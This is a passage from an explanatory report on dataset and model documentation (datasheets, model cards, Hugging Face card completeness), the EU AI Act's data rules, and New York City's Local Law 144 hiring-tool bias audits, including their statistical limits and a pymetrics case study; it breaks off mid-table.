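*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page description of a trained model, as a companion to the datasheet. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results should cover each group separately, as well as combinations of groups. The paper illustrates why combinations matter with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company couldn't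 have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people, but the women it hired were white and the Black people were men.

### The questions in a datasheet

The questions follow the life of a dataset. These are some of the main ones, in shortened form:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset? Who paid for it? |
| Composition | What does each record represent? Is the dataset a sample, and is the sample representative? What is the label? What is missing or wrong? Which groups does it identify, and how large are they? |
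| Collection | How and when did the creators get the data? How did they choose the sample? Did the people in it consent? |
| Cleaning and labeling | What did the creators change? Did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | What have people used it for? Could anything about it lead to unfair treatment? Which tasks is it unfit for? |
| Distribution | Who can get the data, and under what license? |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset? Will they correct and update it? |

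Gebru and her co-authors tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other stages. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

### An example from lending

The lender below is invented. The last column gives the change that each entry should make a reader look for.

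| Entry | Answer | Change to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicting repayment of three-year personal loans | A new product, for which the same features may predict repayment differently (concept shift) |
| People | 40,000 borrowers at 12 city branches, 32,000 from group a and 8,000 from group b | Different group shares at new branches |
| Features | Credit history under two years: 20% of group a, 25% of group b. Self-employed: 1,200 people, 100 of them in group b | More newcomers or self-employed applicants (covariate shift) |
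| Label | Repaid in full within three years: 92% of group a, 90% of group b | A change in either group's base rate (label shift) |
| Selection | Approved applicants only. Officers interviewed everyone and refused anyone earning under $20,000 | A looser lending policy, which would admit people whose repayment nobody has observed |
| Period | Loans made from 2019 to 2021, at an average interest rate of 6% | Higher rates or a recession (concept shift) |
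| Cleaning | Branch median used for missing incomes: 4% of group a, 15% of group b | Better income records, which would change the features of people who are otherwise the same |
| Unfit uses | Mortgages, business loans, applicants outside the city | Any use on this list |
| Maintenance | Data team, last update January 2025 | Anything that has happened since |

The entry on selection contains information that the loan records don't. Because of the interviews and the income floor, the lender can't safely use these records to estimate error rates for all applicants.

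The datasheet's entry on data cleaning matters because a filled-in income looks the same as a real one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that datasheets record why the creators filled in missing values instead of deleting the incomplete records, and what the filled-in values mean. It also recommends that organizations exclude any training dataset without a datasheet from their registries.

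### What the reader must know about the target

Suppose the lender plans to open a branch in a farming region. The datasheet lists only 100 self-employed borrowers from group b. If 90 of them repaid and the model approves 80% of those 90, the estimated true positive rate could be off by about 8 percentage points either way. How much this matters depends on how many self-employed people from group b will apply at the new branch, which the lender would have to learn from a census or from the first applications. Having so few records is a reason to test the model, but it doesn't establish that the model is biased. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, deleting a whole group from the training data often made little difference to the gap between groups.

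A datasheet can also help a reader rule out an unsuitable use, if the reader knows who will apply and for what. This lender's datasheet clearly excludes the farming branch. It is less clear about a phone app for city customers, because the app might attract applicants from elsewhere. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators can't foresee every use, so a use missing from the list of exclusions isn't necessarily safe.

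To compare the source population with the target, a lender needs the same figures for the target, broken down by group. If 60% of group b's applicants at the new branch have short credit histories, compared with 25% in the datasheet, the total variation distance between the two populations is at least 0.35. The lender then knows that the selection rate for group b could move by 35 percentage points or more.

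Matching figures are much less informative. Suppose that in both source and target, half of group b have short credit histories and half have low incomes. In the source, nobody in the group has both drawbacks, while in the target, the same half has both. A classifier that refuses anyone with both therefore refuses nobody from group b in the source and half of the group in the target. The distance between the populations is 1, although every share in the datasheet matches. A datasheet that lists one feature at a time can establish a minimum distance, but a fairness guarantee needs a maximum. To get closer to a maximum, the lender has to compare the records themselves.

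If a model card gives each group's error rates, the lender can also estimate how a change in a group's base rate alone would affect that group's selection rate. The lender still has to find the new base rate. It can't directly compare the repayment rate in the datasheet with a rate for everyone in the new region, because the datasheet covers only borrowers whom officers approved.

Documentation can also help assign responsibility. The datasheet names a team to ask about errors, and a company that ignores an exclusion written in it can't easily claim not to have known. But a reader also has to know whom the system now serves and who monitors its results for them, because the data team may never see another company's applicants.

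Documentation can contain statements about responsibility instead of evidence. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million documentation pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models and datasets. They found 1,394 that mentioned the EU's AI Act. In 81% of these, the owner claimed to comply, assigned responsibility to someone else or classified the system under the Act. The statements they read mostly addressed who was responsible for compliance rather than how anyone had achieved it.

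### How complete the records are

Hugging Face calls its documentation pages "cards". In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card for 71.1% of 1,028,533 datasets and 66.4% of 3,030,698 models, but they checked only that the file existed. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reports that 58.2% of 24,065 datasets had a card in March 2023. Nearly half of those cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had any documentation on their cards.

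Popular datasets had much more complete cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up just 2.1% of the text.

More recent results are no better on the entries that matter most for bias. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, analyzed 11,682 datasets that had a card and at least 500 downloads. Citing that study, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that 3.47% of the cards described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found an equivalent section in 9% of 321 cards. The two studies counted differently, so the lower figure isn't evidence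 of a decline.

In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) examined 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and Zenodo, a research archive. They looked for a complete chain of provenance, which had to show who was accountable for the data, where the data came from and how to trace them. Such chains were extremely rare, even among datasets used to train models. Completeness was more closely related to a dataset's popularity on the platform than to its use in training.

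*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest detailed study of model cards. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face (42.8%) had a card. The table shows how many of those cards had each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

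The evaluation sections usually gave one result for the whole test set, not the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which information about bias was reported for 18% and training datasets were disclosed for only 14%. A good datasheet is of little use to someone who doesn't know which dataset a model was trained on. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found more complete model cards in a sample of 100, with technical details in over 90% and unsuitable uses in about 60%, but such a small sample is weak evidence about the platform as a whole.

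Hugging Face hosts many hobby projects and abandoned experiments. Banks and hospitals rarely publish their data there, so their internal records could be much better or much worse.

### Whether documentation changes anything

Few experiments test whether documentation changes what developers do. In one, a Hugging Face employee who worked with Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that it left alone.

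Downloads rose by 29% in a batch of 16 models, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In a batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison models. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads.

Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that people used the models more fairly, because a better card might attract users for whom the model is unsuitable. Researchers could test the effect on fairness more directly by giving a datasheet to some developers but not others, setting them all the same task, and comparing the gaps between groups in their finished models on one target population.

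Developers may also leave out the most awkward information. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes interviews and similar research in which developers chose which ethical issues to document. Software can fill in the empty sections, but developers then lose a chance to think about their choices. In Liang and colleagues' sample, model-building tools had generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections from a template.

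### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make careful work on training data compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include systems for employment and credit assessment. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Among other things, they must:

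- keep track of where the data came from and how they prepared it
- set out their assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take steps to reduce them
- identify gaps in the data and how to address them.

The data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's summary of the article leaves out "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound impossible to meet. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. As far as the system's purpose requires, the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioral and functional setting in which it will be used. A lender that planned to use its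 city model at a farming branch would therefore have to consider whether its data suited that branch.

Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups. Its standard for the data is the intended setting, which can differ from the actual one. According to an explanatory passage on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* page, regulators should presume a system meets the relevant data requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting. That is a sensible test of preparation, but the applicants may still change after launch.

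These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

High-risk systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A change in who applies for loans is probably not a change in design, so an old credit model could be used on a very different population without having to comply with Article 10.

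The same regulation lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data is not sufficient. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender that has deleted the data will have to collect it again to check whether a later population shift has brought the bias back.

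### Unseen flaws, old records and web-scale data

Even a flawless datasheet doesn't close any gap until someone changes the data, the model or the way people use it. The people who write it can record only the flaws they know about. If a biased manager scored the résumés in a hiring dataset, the datasheet might correctly list the label as "manager's score" without mentioning the bias. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet isn't meant as proof of what a dataset contains.

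The lender's datasheet will always accurately describe the loans made from 2019 to 2021. But if a large employer closes in 2027, the 90% repayment rate recorded for group b will become a poor guide to new applicants. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version of a dataset, which helps only if someone collects new data. For data that change constantly, they suggest adapting the questions, for example by recording how many records arrive per second instead of the total.

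Text from the web is harder still to document. Its collectors usually can't ask the writers for their age, ethnicity or consent. Sometimes they can describe the writers as a group. For the emails of the energy company Enron, for example, there is information about the workforce but not about each employee. But there is no list of the people who wrote billions of web pages.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A recruiter might learn from it that a model was trained on news sites and forums, but probably not how those texts describe women and men at work. Wang and colleagues could examine what Olmo-3's alignment data contained about different groups only because its developer had released the data.

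## What bias audits measure and what they miss

In a bias audit, someone inside or outside the company measures how a system's results differ between groups of people. An audit can reveal gaps that nobody recorded in the system's documentation, which describes the records behind it.

Most of the public evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to score or screen people for jobs and promotions. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

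### The choices behind an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests, at least, for unequal effects by race, ethnicity and sex. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, specified some of the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The last column of the table gives the minimum under that rule.

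| Part | What someone has to settle | New York's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Unequal selection, unequal errors or something else | Unequal selection or scoring |
| Access | Outputs only, records of use, or code and training data | Not specified |
| Data | Whose applications, and from when | Records of past use, from one employer or several, or test data if there are too few |
| Groups | Which traits, and which combinations | Sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined |
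| Measure | How to compare the groups | Impact ratio, against the most selected group |
| Verdict | What result counts as a failure | None |

The kind of access an auditor has limits what they can find out. An outsider who can see only a hiring system's outputs can submit matched pairs of invented applications, much as researchers give matched prompts to language models. But because the applications are invented, this test can't measure selection rates among the employer's real applicants.

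Records of a tool's use show the rate at which it selects people from each group, but not why the rates differ. If the tool selects women at a lower rate, the cause might be the tool or a difference between the men and women who applied. The auditor also depends on the employer or vendor for complete records.

An auditor who has the code and the training data can look for causes of bias, for example by checking whether the tool learned from a biased manager's scores. The auditor still needs the records to see who applies. Most employers rent their hiring software, and according to *Null Compliance*, neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

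New York's audit is also narrow. It compares selection rates or scores across groups, so a tool that chose candidates at random would do well on it. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences in scores and ignores whether the scores are valid. Validity is harder to check because employers can observe job performance only for the people they hire, which is known as the selective labels problem.

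### How certain an impact ratio is

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold. The figure is exact for these 200 people, but it is uncertain whether the tool tends to select women less often or this batch of applicants happened to turn out that way.

A standard test divides the gap in selection rates by the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

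z = (rate for men − rate for women) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/number of men + 1/number of women))

Here p is the overall selection rate, 0.445. The denominator is 0.070, so z is 0.11/0.070, or about 1.6. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| | 100 men and 100 women | 1,000 men and 1,000 women |
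|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| z | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Probability of so large a gap by chance | 12% | Less than one in a million |
| Plausible range for the underlying ratio | 0.57 to 1.07 | 0.71 to 0.86 |

If an audit finds a ratio of 0.78 with 100 people in each group, the result is compatible with a severe disparity and with none. With 1,000 in each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap, so the auditor can be confident that the tool favors men. But the range of plausible ratios still includes the threshold of 0.8, so the auditor can't tell whether the tool falls above or below it. Settling that would take about 15,000 people in each group.

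Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives a smaller example. A firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 against men. The paper also warns that with enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a tool selected 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the z-score would be 4.5, although the impact ratio would be 0.98.

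Dividing by the rate of the most selected group can also make an unbiased tool look biased when there are many small groups. New York's combinations of sex and race or ethnicity make 14 groups. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection and each group has 30 applicants, the highest group rate will typically be about 65% and the lowest about 35% by luck, so the lowest impact ratio will be around 0.5. With 1,000 applicants per group, it will typically be about 0.9.

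DCWP's own two invented example audits have this weakness. In one, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American women, seven of whom the tool selected. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. In the other, ten of the 14 groups have 12 people or fewer.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's numbers and the reason for the omission. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but the smallest groups may get no assessment. The rule mentions a "statistically significant bias audit" without defining it, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to common questions, confirms that the agency has set no specific requirement.

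### Why the cutoff matters

An impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the more selective employer falls below the four-fifths threshold. Yet the gap in hiring rates amounts to five jobs per 1,000 Black applicants at the more selective employer and 170 at the other.

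For tools that give scores, New York's rule has the auditor calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 50 in group A and 48 in group B.

| Cutoff | Group a above it | Group b above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
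| 35 | 93% | 90% | 0.97 |
| 49 (the median) | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 65 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 0.67 |

An employer that interviewed only people with scores above 65 could publish an audit with a ratio of 0.85. The audit would be correct and follow the rule, but it would describe a selection the employer never makes.

### Applicants whose group nobody knows

Employers usually learn an applicant's sex and race from a voluntary form, and many people leave it blank. An auditor who excludes these people implicitly assumes that the tool treats them like applicants of the same sex and race who filled it in. The table shows how wrong the result can be for two tools, each with 200 applicants of unknown sex.

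| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Women selected | 150 of 300 | 114 of 300 |
| Published impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| People of unknown sex selected | 40 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Ratio if all of them are women | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The missing information hides a disparity in the first tool and creates one in the second.

In 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, published a simple way to calculate how far missing data could move a result. If x people have no recorded group, the selection rate of any one group must lie between

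selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all the missing people belong to the group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit also counts them all as members of the group, but assumes that the tool selected them. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate gives the limits for the impact ratio, with the other groups' rates held constant.

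One of DCWP's hypothetical audits leaves out 250 people whose group is unknown. Among the rest, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants. Their published ratio is 0.84, but the formula gives limits of 0.51 and 1.27. For women, a much larger group, the published ratio is 0.98 and the limits are 0.81 and 1.17. As with corrupted records, the possible error depends on how many people are missing relative to the size of the group.

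These extremes are unlikely, because the people whose group is unknown would all have to come from one group. But they show how much the published figure depends on an unchecked assumption. DCWP doesn't let auditors use software to guess people's groups. That rule prevents wrong guesses from shrinking the measured gap, but it leaves people whose group is unknown out altogether.

### What New York's law requires

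An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it at least once a year. The auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website that gives the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it, but the rule doesn't require it to offer them another way to apply.

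Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. DCWP's guide states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Vendors sometimes supply a threshold. For example, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* classes a ratio below 0.8 as potential adverse impact.

Other laws still apply to what the audit finds. Raghavan and Kim explain that US courts treat a ratio below four-fifths as neither necessary nor sufficient to prove unlawful disparate impact. If there is strong statistical evidence of a disparity, the employer must show that its procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if a less discriminatory procedure would have worked as well. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts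 the city's law with an amended state law that includes a similar test. A published audit can therefore lead to a lawsuit, which gives employers a reason not to publish one.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers had posted under the law. The city keeps no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

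In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men and women as a whole. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a group of non-white applicants less than four-fifths as often as a group of white applicants. The other 59% followed no clear pattern, as one would expect if some came from chance differences between small groups.

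In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose race or sex the auditor didn't know, and in several these people far outnumbered those whose group was known. Gerchick and colleagues applied their formula to the audits that gave enough detail. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if those people were distributed among the groups in the same way as the others.

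About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. DCWP's only requirement for test data is that auditors explain where they got it. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Such scores have the same distribution in every group, so any gap between groups is due to chance and the audit provides no information about the tool. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

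The audits that used real records often combined data from several employers, which the law allows. Pooling can hide a disparity at one of them. If a large employer selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, and a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95 in the pooled data but 0.5 at the small employer. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits of HireVue's software on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses. Auditors can also pool different kinds of jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that passed audits while discriminating by race and role.

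Auditors didn't calculate the ratio consistently. It should divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had used a different comparison group. The choice of comparison group can change the result a great deal. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the lowest has a ratio of 0.75 compared with the first group and 0.90 compared with the second.

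Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any biases, although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

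### Who publishes and who checks

The published audits aren't a random sample of hiring tools. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers several months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Local Law 144 applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the output. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may think its tool isn't covered, or may have had an audit and decided not to post it. *Null Compliance* takes its title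 from the fact that outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

The penalties give employers little reason to publish when in doubt. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Employers with bad results have the most to lose by posting them, which may be why nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. A high average among published audits is therefore weak evidence that hiring tools in general treat groups equally.

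The city itself did little checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". DCWP had identified one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible violations when they looked at the same companies. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two complaints about such tools during the review period.

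Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and therefore benefits from stricter enforcement. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, track complaints and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to search systematically for violations before receiving complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. It said that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

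Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Hoodline reports on a bill for a city office that would take complaints about AI, and City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More staff could catch employers that skip audits or use invalid data, but they couldn't use Local Law 144 to make an employer fix a disparity, because the law doesn't require employers to do so.

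### Last year's applicants

Even a thorough audit provides evidence only about the people in its data, at the time they applied. An employer that completes an audit in January 2026 with records from 2025 can rely on it until January 2027, when the oldest records will be two years old. If a recruitment campaign has brought in different applicants since 2025, the audit doesn't cover them.

The audit deadline also depends only on the date, not on whether the vendor has changed the tool. If a vendor refits its model in March, an audit from January describes a model that nobody uses any more. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether two audits covered the same version, because many listed no version number.

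Repeating the audit each year limits how long a new disparity can go unnoticed, if the auditor uses new records. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 report, so they added no information about how the tool treated new applicants.

Detecting a change in the gap between two groups takes more data than detecting the gap itself. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men every year, but the number of women it selects falls from 450 of 1,000 one year to 400 of 1,000 the next. The impact ratio drops from 0.90 to 0.80. The gap is statistically significant in each year, but the change between years is not, because its z-score is about 1.7. An employer of ordinary size could see its ratio rise and fall for several years without knowing whether the changes were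 due to chance.

Small employers can combine several years instead. If 100 men and 100 women apply each year, and 50% of the men and 39% of the women are selected, a single year's data probably won't show a statistically significant difference. Five years combined give a z-score of about 3.5. But combining years makes sense only if the tool and the applicants have stayed much the same, which is one of the things a yearly audit is supposed to check.

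### Tuning a system to the test

Developers know in advance how an auditor will measure their tool. Raghavan and Kim describe a common procedure in hiring software. The developer builds a model and compares selection rates across groups. If the differences are large, the developer removes the features that contribute to them, rebuilds the model and repeats the process until the model passes.

Adjusting a model to narrow gaps in selection rates between groups can reduce bias, for example by removing a feature that has little to do with the job. Raghavan and Kim worry that developers will focus on the rates and lose interest in why the disparity arose. Courts and regulators use selection rates to decide which procedures to examine more closely, so a developer who builds a model to pass that test may avoid scrutiny even if the model treats people unfairly in ways the rates don't show.

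An employer can pass the test by choosing a convenient cutoff. In the earlier example, where group a averages 50 and group b averages 48, it could pass everyone above 35 and report a ratio of 0.97. If it then interviewed those applicants from the highest score down and stopped at 65, it would interview the same people as with a cutoff of 65 from the start, which gave a ratio of 0.67. Raghavan and Kim point out that a first screening step can pass the test this way even though the ranking behind it puts one group at a disadvantage later.

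Repeated testing can also produce a pass by luck. If a model has an underlying impact ratio of 0.75 and selects half of the men, a test on 100 men and 100 women will measure a ratio above 0.8 about 35% of the time. A developer who tried five such models would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one pass if the results were independent. In practice, models tested on the same people tend to pass or fail together, so the chance would be lower, but the model that passed would still look fairer than it is. Testing it on people the developer hasn't used to choose between models would correct this.

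An auditor or employer can also choose which records to use. DCWP's guide doesn't forbid limiting them to a region or a period, though the audit should explain why. Gerchick and colleagues compare the danger to "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they want.

Under a new Connecticut law, courts hearing discrimination claims about automated hiring tools may consider anti-bias testing as evidence of compliance, according to lawyers at Epstein Becker Green. That encourages companies to test, but it also gives them a stronger reason to pick an easy test.

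Raghavan and Kim want developers to keep comparing selection rates. They also argue that a developer can learn much more than a court can, because the training data include outcomes. Unlike an auditor who sees only last year's selections, the developer can check whether the model predicts performance equally well for each group and can compare alternative models before choosing one.

### Disparities that audits exposed

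Without Local Law 144, most of the racial disparities in those 116 audits would probably have stayed private. The published summaries don't show whether any employer repaired its tool as a result, because the law doesn't require employers to report repairs. The best evidence that audits can lead to repairs comes from elsewhere.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They could see only the programs' outputs. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the results for each combination of sex and skin tone. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, but many on darker-skinned women. The companies released new versions, which Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

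| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, still had high error rates. This suggests that general progress in the technology doesn't fully explain the improvement at the other three companies. But both audits used the same portraits, so the companies could have tuned their programs to pictures of that kind. The second audit can't show how far the error rates fell for ordinary photographs in poor light.

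Auditors with access to records can find the cause of a disparity as well as the disparity itself. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They had the scores, medical records and costs of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This was because the score predicted future spending, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses.

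The developer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as spending. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% smaller. That figure comes from the developer's records, so a hospital adopting the new version would still have to check it on its own patients.

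## One hiring vendor: debiased models, an audit and the results in use

Outsiders rarely get to see both how a company debiases its models and how those models then treat people. Researchers have studied both at pymetrics, which screens job applicants by how they play short online games. One team read the code and found that it tested models for bias as the company had said. But another team analyzed the results for real applicants and found large racial disparities for some positions.

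### How pymetrics debiased a model

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built its models in 2020. Each model started from three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "In group" | 50 to 100 of the employer's successful employees in the job | Examples of what to look for |
| "Out group" | Past players who resemble the likely applicants | Comparison |
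| "Bias group" | Usually more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race, balanced by group | Testing for bias |

The vendor trained the model to find patterns of play that distinguished the successful employees from the comparison sample. The model then scored applicants by how closely their play resembled that of the successful employees.

pymetrics used the bias group, its test set, to decide which features of the games a model could keep. A search tried different combinations of features and, for each resulting model, calculated the impact ratio of the group with the lowest pass rate. The company said it deployed a model only if this ratio was at least 0.8 at two cutoffs, the 50th and the 70th percentile of scores.

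Suppose a model passes 54% of white players and 41% of Black players at the lower cutoff, a ratio of 0.76. If much of the gap comes from one game, the search can drop that game's features, and the pass rates might become 52% and 46%, a ratio of 0.88. But if the new model passes 33% and 25% at the higher cutoff, the ratio there is still 0.76 and the search has to continue. If no combination of features met the standard, staff could ask the employer to reconsider which employees counted as successful, or abandon the model.

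The rule limits the gap but doesn't remove it. A model that passes 50% of white players and 41% of Black players has a ratio of 0.82, so pymetrics could deploy it. The company instructs staff to choose the less biased of two models when both predict equally well, according to documentation quoted in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues. Staff could therefore choose a model that predicted better even if its ratio was close to 0.8.

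### What the auditors checked

Four researchers from Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020 and published the results in 2021. They asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company describes? | Yes, for five racial or ethnic groups and two sexes |
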